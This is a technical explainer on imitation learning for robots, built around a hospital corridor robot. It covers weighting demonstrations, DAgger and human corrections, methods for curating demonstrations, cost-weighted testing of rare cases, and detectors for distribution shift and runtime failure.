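Before choosing a method, the technician should remove or mark poor demonstrations and add demonstrations to any important category that has none. The choice then depends on what the technician knows about the ward and the recordings.

| What the teacher knows | Reasonable choice | What it serves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment shares; all mistakes cost about the same | Importance weights | Deployment average | One or two recordings may carry most of the weight |
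| Deployment shares and costs | Importance weights multiplied by cost | Expected harm in deployment | A wrong cost changes the behaviour as much as a wrong share |
| Costs, but not deployment shares | Cost weights for several plausible shares, compared in tests | Expected harm over a range of wards | The true share may lie outside the range |
| Case labels only; the cases are about equally hard | Equal weights, or a rising temperature if the counts differ greatly | Average over cases, or a compromise with the recorded mix | The result depends on how someone divides the cases |
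| Case labels only; some cases are harder, and the demonstrations are good | Re-Mix, ProMix or a learned reference | Worst group, relative to what a policy can learn | Common cases may get worse, and harm plays no part |
| None of these; one competent teacher and unbroken recordings | DrilDICE, compared with plain cloning | Worst case among distributions a policy could produce | The evidence comes from simulation, with correct actions throughout |
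| None of these; demonstrations of unknown quality | No weights until someone has labelled a sample | The recorded mix | The recorded mix may be far from the ward's |

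## Adding examples from situations the robot itself reaches

No choice of weights can supply the missing examples of getting away from a wall, but the robot will eventually reach the wall by itself. An expert can then add the missing example to the training data by supplying the correct action for that situation.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

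1. The expert demonstrates the task, and behaviour cloning produces a first policy.
2. The robot runs the policy.
3. The expert labels every state in the run with the action that would have been right, whatever the robot did.
4. The labelled states join all the earlier examples, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

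The expert can also choose some of the robot's actions. In round i, the expert picks each action with probability βᵢ, and the policy picks it otherwise. βᵢ starts at 1 and shrinks in later rounds, because the first policies are poor and would fill the data with situations that later policies never reach.

In behaviour cloning, errors can compound and grow with the square of the task's length. If the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

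DAgger trains the policy on states from its own runs, so ε can measure disagreement there instead. Imagine that the policy drives for a while and the expert then takes over for the rest of the task. Letting the policy drive for one more step adds no cost if it picks the expert's action. If it picks another action, it adds at most u, the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause when an expert drives afterwards. Adding up all T steps gives

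extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

If T = 100, ε = 0.001, and an expert needs three steps to recover from a mistake, the limit is 10 wrong steps for cloning and 0.3 for DAgger. For a task twice as long, the limits are 40 and 0.6.

The advantage disappears if nobody can recover from the mistake. When a wrong turn sends the robot down a staircase, u is about as large as T, and the two limits grow in the same way. DAgger's ε may also be the larger of the two, because getting away from a wall may be harder to learn than driving down the middle.

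Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, using a simple linear controller that steered the kart from coarse images. Adding ordinary demonstrations did not reduce the number of falls, because the person's laps were all alike and rarely showed a recovery. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so it had never shown how to get free. The policy trained with DAgger learned to do this from its own runs, but the early runs skewed the data because they contained many near-identical moments of Mario stuck in one place. Halving the expert's share of control each round, instead of dropping it to zero after the first, raised the average distance slightly,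 from 2,980 to 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's occasional moves freed Mario and made the data more varied.

### What the robot's own runs leave unchanged

DAgger closes the gap between the states an expert visits and those the policy visits. To see what it leaves alone, take the formula for the probability of a run that Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, use:

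p(run) = p(x₀) × Πₜ p(uₜ | xₜ) × p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, uₜ)

Here x₀ is the starting state, and uₜ is the action in state xₜ. A new policy changes only the factor p(uₜ | xₜ). Whoever sets up the runs still determines p(x₀), including how often a colleague is waiting behind the door. If the technician stages an encounter in half the training runs, DAgger will produce a policy suited to a ward where people step out half the time.

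In the example of the shadow under the door, suppose the first 100 recordings contain 50 encounters, so that stopping is correct for 40 of the 45 shadows, or 89 per cent. The table shows how that percentage changes as the robot's own labelled runs are added to the data.

| Passes added | Staged, half with encounters | Ordinary ward passes, 1% with encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 32% |
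| 10,000 | 89% | 11% |

The true figure for the ward is 7.5 per cent. Even after 10,000 ordinary passes, the figure in the collection does not quite reach this, because DAgger keeps the staged recordings.

### Correcting compared with demonstrating

Laskey and colleagues call ordinary demonstration human-centred, because the person's driving determines which states enter the data, and they call DAgger robot-centred. They doubted that robot-centred collection would still help with more flexible policies and real people.

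They first compared the two methods in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, with a program as the expert. Robot-centred collection did better when the policy was a simple linear classifier, but both methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate when the policy was a deep decision tree that could represent the expert's behaviour. This remained true when some labels were random, although both methods then needed more data.

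Robot-centred collection can also fail where demonstration succeeds. In another simulation, a robot had to steer to a target, and it became four times as heavy in a region that the expert never entered. The policy trained on demonstrations matched the expert. Under robot-centred collection, the robot's early mistakes took it into that region, so the policy had to fit one linear rule to two kinds of steering and never matched the expert.

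Laskey and colleagues prove that the same can happen with unlimited data. Their example is a robot that makes three moves down a branching path and can learn only "always left" or "always right". "Always left" is the better rule, although a robot already on the right-hand side should go right. Suppose a left turn at the top slips to the right one time in four. An expert's demonstration is then left, left, left three times in four and left, right, right otherwise. If the first few demonstrations contain more rights than lefts, the robot starts with "always right". Every later run adds one left label and two right ones, so the rule never changes. The chance of starting with "always right" is 25 per cent with one initial demonstration and 1.6 per cent with five.

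Ten students then taught a real robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. The policy was a neural network that used images from an overhead camera. Each student gave 20 initial demonstrations with a game controller. For one version of the policy, they added 40 more demonstrations. For the other, they watched 40 of the robot's runs on video at half speed and used a mouse to enter what it should have done. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and those trained with corrections about 40 per cent.

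Part of the trouble was the labelling. Five of the students watched recordings of their own demonstrations and tried to reproduce their controller commands. The correlation between the original commands and the labels was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it. People steering a robot can see the effect of each command and adjust the next one, but the students labelling with the mouse had no such feedback.

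The result therefore partly reflects that interface. The students also gave only two rounds of corrections, compared with up to 20 for the racing kart. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a person's corrections are as accurate as a program's.

### Late and excessive corrections

In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues accept that people label badly and try to correct the labels. Their method assumes that each person errs in a consistent way, for example by turning the wheel too far or reacting too late.

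Each person first watches prepared runs in a driving simulator and turns a steering wheel to show how the car should steer. A planning program has already worked out the best steering for every moment of these runs. A neural network learns to predict the difference between the best steering and the person's. Its inputs are the person's corrections just before and after each moment and a short list of numbers that describes that person's style. When the person later teaches a new task, the network adjusts each correction before it enters the training data.

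Schrum and colleagues trained the network with 76 people and tested it with 42 others. In the prepared runs, the network brought the 42 people's labels 37.6 per cent closer to the best labels. All 42 then used each of three methods to teach a car to drive to an orange ball without hitting anything.

| Method | Average final distance from the ball | Times the car reached the ball, with cloning as 1 |
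|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28.2 | 1 |
| DAgger | 24.8 | about 1.2 |
| MIND MELD | 20.4 | 2.6 |

Here, unlike in the robot arm test, uncorrected DAgger ended closer to the goal than cloning, and the difference was statistically significant. Collecting labels in situations the robot itself reaches can therefore help even when the labels are poor. The later a person tended to react, the more MIND MELD gained over DAgger, which supports the idea that late corrections were one of DAgger's problems.

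Schrum and colleagues needed a program that gave the right answer in the prepared runs. A hospital could obtain such a program for steering around a box, but could hardly obtain one for judging whether someone is about to step out of a doorway. Most participants were students, and the experiment did not use a real robot.

### Robots that ask for help

Labelling every state is tiring, and most of the labels only confirm what the robot already does. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), the robot asks for help only when it is unsure, and shows its planned action when it asks. The teacher can approve the plan or demonstrate a better one. If the robot planned to pick up a stapler instead of a mug, the teacher can still store that plan as a correct example of picking up a stapler.

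The robot asks when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and the method adjusts the threshold to meet a target that the user sets. One possible target is sensitivity, the share of wrong plans that reach the teacher. The robot also asks at random with probability r, however sure it is. If the threshold alone catches a share g of the wrong plans, the total is

sensitivity = g + r(1 − g)

To catch 90 per cent of wrong plans with r = 0.2, the threshold must catch 87.5 per cent of them, because random questions catch a fifth of the rest. Random questions are also the method's only source of labels for high-confidence plans, so they are needed to estimate how many of those plans are wrong.

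In simulated tabletop tasks, ASkDAgger did at least as well as a version without its methods for reusing and replaying plans, and it needed considerably fewer demonstrations from the teacher. The gains were clearest with objects that the training instructions had never mentioned, because the robot had sometimes picked one up by mistake and the teacher had stored the attempt under the object's correct name.

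The method suits decisions that leave time to show a person the plan, such as where to grasp an object. A technician could approve the linen robot's plan to drive past a half-open door, but not each steering command, which the robot issues ten times a second.

Some researchers try to do without the person. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (Yoon and Seo, 2026) describes a classifier that learns to tell expert recordings from recordings of unknown quality. The classifier then scores the robot's own actions in use, and the robot learns most from those that look most like an expert's, but only when it detects that conditions have changed. Yoon and Seo tested the method on simulated robots in noisy conditions. The classifier learns what good behaviour looks like from the original recordings, so if no expert ever drove around a parked bed, it has little basis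 for judging the robot's attempts to do so.

### Corrections are a selected sample

In other methods, a person watches the robot and takes over when something goes wrong. Schrum and colleagues mention HG-DAgger, in which the expert decides when to step in. This saves effort and lets the person steer with normal feedback, but the robot's mistakes then determine which examples enter the data.

The corridor robot, for example, stops at every shadow and drives past every other door. A supervisor watches it make 10,000 passes on the ward and corrects every mistake.

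| What the robot saw | Someone stepping out | Nobody there | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 80 passes; robot stopped | 990 passes; robot stopped needlessly | 990, all "drive on" |
| No shadow | 20 passes; robot did not stop | 8,910 passes; robot drove on | 20, all "stop" |

Each correction is right, but a policy trained only on the corrections would learn the reverse of the correct behavior, driving past every shadow and stopping at every door without one. The corrections don't include the 80 passes in which the robot correctly stopped for someone, because nobody had a reason to step in.

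Giving corrections extra weight causes a milder form of the same error. Corrections make up about 10 per cent of these passes. If a developer raises the corrections' share of the loss to half, each correction counts 8.9 times as much as an uncorrected pass. The table shows how often the action in the weighted data is a stop.

| Training data | Stop when there is a shadow | Stop when there is none |
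|---|---|---|
| All passes, equal weight | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Corrections given half the weight | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Corrections only | 0% | 100% |

When corrections carry half the weight, a shadow in the data looks like a sign that nobody is coming. Oversampling encounters exaggerates the danger at every door, but a shadow still indicates more danger than no shadow. The two methods differ because whether a pass is corrected depends on what the robot did as well as on who was there. A developer who wants to emphasise encounters should therefore add weight to all of them, including the ones the robot handled well.

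Moments when the expert does not correct the robot are therefore worth keeping as training data. Expert Intervention Learning, which Schrum and colleagues describe as building on HG-DAgger, uses both these moments and the expert's interventions. The last few seconds before a takeover are an exception, because the robot was already making a mistake that the expert had not yet reacted to, and training on its actions would teach that mistake.

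Luijkx and colleagues developed a method that makes a robot train on its mistakes sooner and more often. The robot most often replays examples from recent plans that it was confident in but the teacher rejected. It rarely replays recent plans that were both confident and right. The method then multiplies each example's loss by an importance weight. At the setting used in their simulated tasks, these weights cancel the effect of the extra replays on the average loss, so mistakes count towards the final policy only in proportion to their number.

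A developer who omits those importance weights should separately test the robot in ordinary situations, because oversampling difficult segments in the Waymo experiments worsened driving on easy roads.

### Trial runs that sort the demonstrations

A robot's own runs can also show which existing demonstrations to keep. Even if all of them complete the task, some may use a method that works for a person but fails for the robot.

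Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, describe a method called Demo-SCORE. It trains a policy on all the demonstrations and runs versions saved at several points in training. A small classifier then learns from these runs to predict whether a run will succeed, given the robot's position at each moment. The method keeps the version of the classifier that best predicts the outcomes of runs by a policy left out of its training. It applies this classifier to every moment of each demonstration, discards the demonstrations with a low average score and trains the policy again on the rest.

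On a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, average success across six mixes of demonstration styles rose from 79.9 to 94.4 per cent. Ten runs from each saved version were enough for most of the gain. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, success rose by 15 to 40 percentage points, over 30 trials each. For a strawberry on a crowded plate, the method mostly discarded demonstrations that approached from above, which people would have struggled to identify as unreliable.

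Chen and colleagues warn that filtering may reduce the range of states the policy can handle. The danger is greatest for rare cases. If the robot usually fails when a bed blocks the corridor, the classifier may learn that positions beside a bed predict failure. It would then discard the demonstrations the robot most needs, which show how to get past a bed.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on the bookshelf task described earlier, in which a white background misled the robot. The original policy succeeded in 44 per cent of trials. Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute the failures to the book stacked on top of the target, which was present when the robot failed, instead of to the background that caused them.

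CUPID, the method that Agia and colleagues propose, estimates what each demonstration contributed to the result. Let J be the policy's expected score, with +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The influence of a demonstration ξ is the rate at which J would change if training gave ξ slightly more weight, ε:

influence(ξ) = dJ/dε = −∇J · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ)

The last factor, ∇ℓ(ξ), is the gradient of the demonstration's loss with respect to the policy's parameters. H is the curvature of the whole training loss, and H⁻¹ converts that gradient into a shift in the parameters. ∇J converts the shift into a change in the expected score. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss.

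Nobody can calculate ∇J directly, so CUPID estimates the influence from trial runs. For each action in a run, it works out how much each demonstration made that action more likely. It adds up these amounts over the run, multiplies the sum by +1 if the run succeeded or −1 if it failed, and averages over all the runs. Demonstrations that made the actions in failed runs more likely rank lowest.

### The recycling bin

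An experiment called TuckBox shows that a moderate imbalance in the demonstrations can cause complete failure. Agia and colleagues taught a real robot arm to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Some demonstrations slid the bin into place, and half as many first picked it up and moved it. Both methods worked.

For the test, they changed how the mass was distributed inside the bin. The camera image looked the same, but sliding no longer worked reliably. The policy trained on all the demonstrations slid the bin in every trial and never succeeded, although a third of its examples showed a method that would have worked.

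Diffusion policies often settle on one of several demonstrated methods, as in the experiment with the T-shaped block. This one settled on sliding the bin, probably because the demonstrations showed sliding twice as often as picking up. A policy that reproduced the demonstrated frequencies would have picked up the bin in about a third of the runs. The preference for sliding did no harm as long as sliding worked, but the robot had no way to detect when to switch, because the change wasn't visible in the image.

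Demo-SCORE could not help here because its classifier needs both successes and failures, and there were no successes. CUPID can rank demonstrations using failures alone. The sliding demonstrations had made the actions in every failed run more likely, so CUPID ranked them lower. Agia and colleagues used 25 trial runs to rank the demonstrations, then trained new policies on the selected ones. These policies picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of 25 test runs, about as well as policies trained on demonstrations selected with full knowledge of the method each one used.

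Two other methods ranked the demonstrations partly or wholly by quality, which favours consistent movements. Picking up the bin varied more than sliding it, so these methods ranked the useful demonstrations low, and the resulting policies still slid the bin. Selecting demonstrations with CUPID also improved π₀, a large vision-language-action policy, when it was trained further on this task. π₀'s broad earlier training had not prevented it from learning the fragile sliding strategy.

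The robot had to fail under the new conditions before CUPID could identify the cause. Twenty-five failures do little harm when the task involves a bin, but a hospital robot's failures would have to take place in a simulator or with a dummy in the doorway.

The ranking also depends on which trial runs are used. If 1 per cent of passes include an encounter, 25 ordinary passes have only a 22 per cent chance of including one. Without one, the runs provide no direct evidence of how the encounter demonstrations help, and the ranking may put them near the bottom. Agia and colleagues also leave the developer to decide how many demonstrations to keep, and the number needed varied widely in their own tests. One simulated task needed only about 15 per cent of its data, while in another, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

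### Ranking demonstrations of many tasks together

When a robot learns several tasks, a single ranking of the demonstrations can favour some tasks and leave others without examples. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks each demonstration twice, once by its effect on its own task and once by its effect on all the other tasks. It converts each rank to a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for more helpful demonstrations, and multiplies the two. For example, a demonstration that ranks 10th of 50 for its own task gets 0.8. If it ranks in the middle for the other tasks, it gets 0.5 there, and its overall score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

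Ranking examples within each task helps keep the best examples of a rare task even if their influence scores are small. A technician could rank examples separately for encounters, parked beds and ordinary passes, provided that the trial runs include all three. ATHENA also cuts the calculation for a large policy from about 8,055 hours on a graphics processor to 26.

Xu and colleagues tested it on six tasks with a real robot, using 720 demonstrations and 25 trials per task.

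| Demonstrations used to train one policy for all six tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Two-thirds, chosen at random | 50.0% |
| Two-thirds, chosen by ATHENA | 68.0% |

The lead over the random selection is large, but the lead over using all the data is 12 successes in 150 trials, which could be luck. In simulation, with 50 tasks, half the data gave the same success rate as all the data in familiar scenes (43.4 per cent) and a slightly higher rate in altered scenes (17.3 against 15.4 per cent). Xu and colleagues report averages like these as their main result, and an average can rise while performance on one rare task gets worse.

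### A schedule for the corridor robot

A technician can add corrections to the initial demonstrations and still keep track of what is normal on the ward. The proportions below are a starting point. The gradual handover follows Ross and colleagues, and the random share follows Luijkx and colleagues, who used 10 to 20 per cent.

| Stage | Who steers | Which situations | What the technician labels |
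|---|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | Technician | Ordinary passes, plus staged encounters and parked beds | Everything |
| First round of runs | Technician for half the time, robot for the rest | The same kinds, in new places | Everything |
| Second round | Technician for a quarter of the time | The same kinds, in new places | Everything |
| Later rounds | Robot, with the technician ready to take over | Ordinary shifts, with separate staged sessions | Corrections, requests for help and a random 20% of passes |
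| Regular service | Robot, with staff able to stop it | Whatever happens on the ward | Corrections, requests for help and a random 10% of passes |

After each round, the policy trains again on all the data. Each recording should have a note of whether it was staged, corrected, requested by the robot or drawn at random. During takeovers, the technician should steer with the joystick where possible instead of labelling a video afterwards, because Laskey and colleagues' students had trouble with that kind of labelling.

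Because the draw is random, weighting the labelled passes can restore the ward's mix. A pass that the technician would have labelled anyway, because of a correction or a request, gets a weight of 1. A pass labelled only because of a 10 per cent draw gets a weight of 10, since it represents ten similar passes. In the earlier example with 10,000 passes, the technician would label the 1,010 passes with mistakes and about 899 of the others. These would include about eight of the 80 encounters that the robot handled correctly, each with a weight of 10. On average, stopping is again the correct action at 7.5 per cent of shadows in the weighted data, and the technician labels about 1,909 passes instead of 10,000.

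Staged recordings do not belong in that calculation, because their frequency reflects the technician's plans. They need the importance weights from the previous section, calculated using the ward's frequencies from the random draw. The technician can then multiply the weight of every encounter by the cost the hospital agreed on.

The random draw cannot replace the staged sessions, because a tenth of 10,000 passes will contain only about ten encounters and perhaps no emergency team. The draw also has to take place before each pass begins. A technician who chooses afterwards which uneventful passes to label will pick interesting ones more often than dull ones, and the weights of 10 will magnify that preference.

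## Testing common and rare situations separately

After each round of training, someone has to decide whether to replace the old policy with the new one. A single success rate is a poor guide because it depends on the mix of situations in the test as well as on the policy.

Suppose rare cases make up 1 per cent of use. Retraining on extra rare-case demonstrations raises success in those cases from 40 to 90 per cent but lowers it in common situations from 98 to 93 per cent.

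| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Success in common situations | 98% | 93% |
| Success in rare cases | 40% | 90% |
| Success on a half-and-half test | 69% | 91.5% |
| Success in use | 97.4% | 93.0% |
| Common failures in 10,000 runs | 198 | 693 |
| Rare failures in 10,000 runs | 60 | 10 |

On the half-and-half test the new policy looks far better, yet in use it fails nearly three times as often. It could still be the right choice. Retraining adds 495 common failures and prevents 50 rare ones, so it pays only if a rare failure costs at least 9.9 times as much as a common one. If d is the rare cases' share of use, the break-even cost ratio is

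[(1 − d) / d] × (fall in common success) / (rise in rare success)

During visiting hours, when someone steps out on 5 per cent of passes, the ratio is 1.9. At night, when someone steps out on 0.1 per cent of passes, it is 99.9. The same retraining can therefore be worthwhile during visiting hours but a mistake at night.

### Setting up the tests

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance as its average over a particular distribution of real environments. A success rate therefore means little until someone names that distribution. The technician can test each type of situation separately and combine the results afterwards:

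1. List the types of situation, with each type's share of use and the cost of a failure in it.
2. Run closed-loop tests of each type, in which the robot's own actions determine what it meets next.
3. Report the failure rate of each type with its uncertainty.
4. Work out the expected cost per run, Σ dᵢ cᵢ fᵢ, where dᵢ is the share of type i in use, cᵢ the cost of a failure and fᵢ the failure rate.

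Testers should write down how many common failures a rare failure counts as before they see the results. Otherwise, someone who already prefers one policy could choose the number that favours it. If a rare failure counts as 5 common ones, the old policy does better, with a weighted total of 498 per 10,000 runs against 743 for the new policy. If it counts as 20, the new policy does better, with 893 against 1,398.

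Comparing the policy's predictions with recorded actions is easier than running a closed-loop test, but it does not show how errors compound. Gao and colleagues advise running new physical trials of any revised policy in the conditions where the earlier version failed, on the tasks it did well, and across representative variation. Testing only the conditions where it failed would have missed the fall from 98 to 93 per cent.

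### How many trials each type needs

If a robot fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 300, this chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. If a robot completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is therefore about 1 per cent. For n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n.

All 300 trials have to be encounters, because 300 ordinary passes on the ward would include only about three encounters. Even if the robot succeeded in all three, its failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent.

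Robot researchers often run far fewer trials. According to *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), ten successes in ten trials give a 95 per cent interval of 72 to 100 per cent for the success rate, and nine successes give 60 to 98 per cent. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated set of robot tasks, recommends at least 100 trials to draw conclusions about a single task. With 100 trials, the uncertainty is still about 10 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50 per cent.

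Comparing two policies takes more trials. Gao and colleagues calculate that an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent requires about 356 trials per policy. The same kind of calculation for the two policies in the table gives about 13 trials each to detect the retrained policy's gain in rare situations, but about 270 each to detect its loss in common ones. A technician who tests each policy 20 times in each kind of situation will probably see the gain and miss the loss. The retrained policy has a 23 per cent chance of completing 20 ordinary passes without a failure.

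When the total number of trials is limited, the costs help to decide how to divide them. The estimate of expected cost is most precise when the number of trials of type i is proportional to

dᵢ cᵢ √(fᵢ(1 − fᵢ))

About 92 per cent of the retrained policy's trials should be rare cases if a rare failure is 1,000 times as bad as a common one, and about 11 per cent if it is 10 times as bad.

Grading each run, instead of recording only pass or fail, can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes a case where establishing a gap between policies took 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with a continuous score. The reduction came from a sequential test, which checks the evidence as it accumulates and stops once it is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents one such test. For the corridor robot, the score could be its distance from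 the person when it stops. The technician should still count collisions separately, because the average distance can improve even if the robot occasionally fails to stop.

These counts assume independent trials. If the same colleague steps out of the same door 300 times, the results provide little evidence of how the robot will behave around other people and other doors.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

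Oversampling, compounding error and poor perception can all produce the same failure. A technician can find out which is responsible by changing one thing at a time. To check for compounding error, they start the robot in a position from the demonstrations, before it has had time to drift. To check perception, they give the robot the true scene in simulation, or make the real one unmistakable by opening the door fully. To check for oversampling, they retrain the robot on the same recordings in different proportions.

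| Symptom | First suspect | Evidence for the training mix | Evidence for compounding error | Evidence for poor perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless caution in ordinary scenes | Too many rare cases in training | The stops become rarer after retraining with the ward's shares | The robot drives on from a demonstrated position but stops once it has drifted | The robot drives on when the doorway is plainly empty |
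| A superficial cue triggers the rare behaviour | The cue accompanied the rare case in the recordings | Changing only the cue changes the behaviour, and recordings that break the link cure it | The cue has an effect only after the robot has drifted | The robot ignores the cue when the real trigger is in plain view |
| Failure only in rare cases | Too few different examples | The robot copes with the recorded rare scenes but not with new ones, and new recordings help | The first action is right, but later ones go wrong | The robot succeeds when it receives the person's true position |
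| Failure only late in a run | Compounding error | The robot also fails from a demonstrated late position, and a larger share of late examples helps | The robot succeeds from a demonstrated late position | The robot fails from that position until it receives the true scene |

More than one test can be positive. The robot that stops for shadows makes fewer needless stops after training on the ward's natural mix, but a sensor that could detect what is behind the door would also reduce them. Frequent stopping may also be right given the hospital's agreed cost ratio.

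To show that the training mix caused a deployed vehicle to brake needlessly, a company would have to retrain the system with the same recordings mixed in different proportions, then compare the two versions on the same roads. A log of the stops would not be enough to identify the cause.

Superficial cues are easier to isolate. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, Majumdar (2025) trained a simulated arm to put a red block in a bowl, using 300 demonstrations with three slightly different combinations of table and bowl colour. Behaviour cloning was nearly perfect on those combinations and much worse on a new one. The errors came from the network that chose where to put the block down. The network that chose where to pick it up still worked, because the block's colour had not changed.

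A contrast set extends this kind of test to many cues. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) changed one aspect of a task at a time and ran the policy again. They added irrelevant objects that were not in the way, or reworded the instruction without changing its meaning. They used the runs to train a failure detector, but the same changes can also reveal that a policy relies on a superficial cue. On the ward, the technician could leave a door half open with nobody behind it, then have someone step out of a door that had been fully closed.

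When a robot fails only in rare cases, new recordings of those cases help show whether it had too few examples or the scene is ambiguous. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses the term epistemic uncertainty for how poorly the training data support a situation. Adding relevant demonstrations reduces this uncertainty but does not reduce ambiguity. If 30 new recordings of parked beds make no difference, the robot may be unable to see how wide a gap the beds leave.

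Compounding error occurred in a real stair-climbing robot. In *ELLIPSE*, Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot on demonstrations from 21 staircases and tested it on four others, with 34 floors in all. At first, the robot drifted off the demonstrated path and ran into handrails, and people had to step in eight times. The researchers then generated laser scans from positions up to 20 centimetres to the side, with waypoints leading back to the path. After the robot was trained with these, people had to step in only once. The researchers added no new staircases to the training data, so the improvement came from covering positions just off the path.

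### Noticing that the ward has changed

A policy that passed its tests can still fail later if the ward changes. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector for gradual changes. A small network receives two images, one from an earlier run and one from the latest, and predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, it can only be right half the time. The detector keeps a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.46 after each right prediction and by 0.54 after each wrong one. An alarm sounds if the score reaches 100. With no change, the two factors average out to 1, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

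In a flight simulator, an aircraft steered along a runway by camera as day turned to night. The detector raised an alarm after an average of 14.5 evening runs, compared with 37 and 161 for two older methods, and it detected the change in all 100 trials. It gave two false alarms in 300 trials without a change. The researchers also tested it on a real robot that glided to a docking target. They covered a little more of the target after each run, and the alarm sounded at run 21, nine runs before the robot first failed.

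Luo and colleagues designed the detector for changes across many runs, not for a single unusual event. It can also miss a change in how often a rare case occurs. The score tends to grow only if the network guesses right more than 62 per cent of the time. Suppose encounters rise from 1 to 5 per cent of passes and nothing else changes. Even a perfect observer comparing one old pass with one new one could tell which was which only 52 per cent of the time, since most pairs contain no encounter. Staff who count encounters would easily notice the change, because they would see about 50 in 1,000 passes instead of 10.

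Another approach is to watch for worse results instead of different images. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) trained an arm to grasp mugs, with a statistical guarantee that it would fail at most 10 per cent of the time in the training conditions. When they gave the real arm bowls, their detector reported a shift after three attempts. The detector does not respond to harmless changes, such as new paint, but it can detect a shift only after the robot has failed. Smaller declines take longer to detect. By one of their formulas, detection would take about 600 runs if the guaranteed limit were 2 per cent and the robot now failed in 7 per cent of runs.

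The remedy depends on what has changed. Gao and colleagues point out that a loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration, but repeated failure on a new object that the robot sees correctly may require more demonstrations.

### Stopping when unsure

A robot can also check for problems during a single run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes Sentinel, a monitor that stops the robot when it gives a warning. The policy plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel compares the overlapping parts and gives a warning if they keep differing. A vision-language model also checks the video for lack of progress.

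On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel caught all ten failures and gave one false alarm in ten successful runs. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent. If it is 10 per cent and Sentinel monitors the first table's policy before retraining, then in 10,000 runs it would interrupt about 974 that would have succeeded and catch at most 258 failures. Because a monitor can also be needlessly cautious, its stops belong in the cost calculation along with the policy's.

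An unfamiliar scene is not in itself a good reason for a robot to stop. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports that, in a simulated box-closing task with altered boxes, detectors based on how unfamiliar the scene looked gave a false alarm in every successful run. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore checks for uncertain actions as well as several unfamiliar observations in a row. In *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), a simulated robot that declined to act 22 per cent of the time had an overall success rate of 70 per cent, compared with 68 per cent when it always acted.

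*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives a rule for when a robot should stop. In its simplest version, the method finds the policies that agree with every demonstration, uses one to control the robot and uses a few others as checks. The robot stops at the first situation in which any of the checks would act differently from the policy in control. The theoretical guarantee is that, with enough data, the robot will seldom stop in the training environment and, in a new one, will do nearly as well as the expert until it stops. The method needs recordings of an expert in the new environment, but they don't have to include the expert's actions.

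The corridor robot has no demonstrations of parked beds, so policies that agree on every recording might disagree about whether to squeeze past a bed. The robot would stop if they disagreed, but this rule would not prevent the needless stops at shadows, because policies trained on the staged recordings would tend to make the same prediction, that someone is probably coming. Detecting that kind of error requires comparing against how often these situations actually occur on the ward.

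Uncertainty estimates can also fail where the robot most needs them. Dong and colleagues had their robot draw regions that should have contained the correct waypoint 90 per cent of the time. On new staircases, without the extra views in training or calibration, the regions contained it only 49 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on how far ahead the waypoint was. With the extra views, they contained it 84 to 92 per cent of the time.

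Monitors need retesting whenever the policy changes. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) used 434 recorded runs of four robot policies to measure how often a monitor scored a failing run as riskier than a successful run of the same task. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The monitor scored 62 per cent on the task it had trained on, but 53.6 per cent after an unannounced switch to another task and another version of the policy. The figure rose to 65.6 per cent when the monitor adjusted after each run based on whether the run had succeeded.

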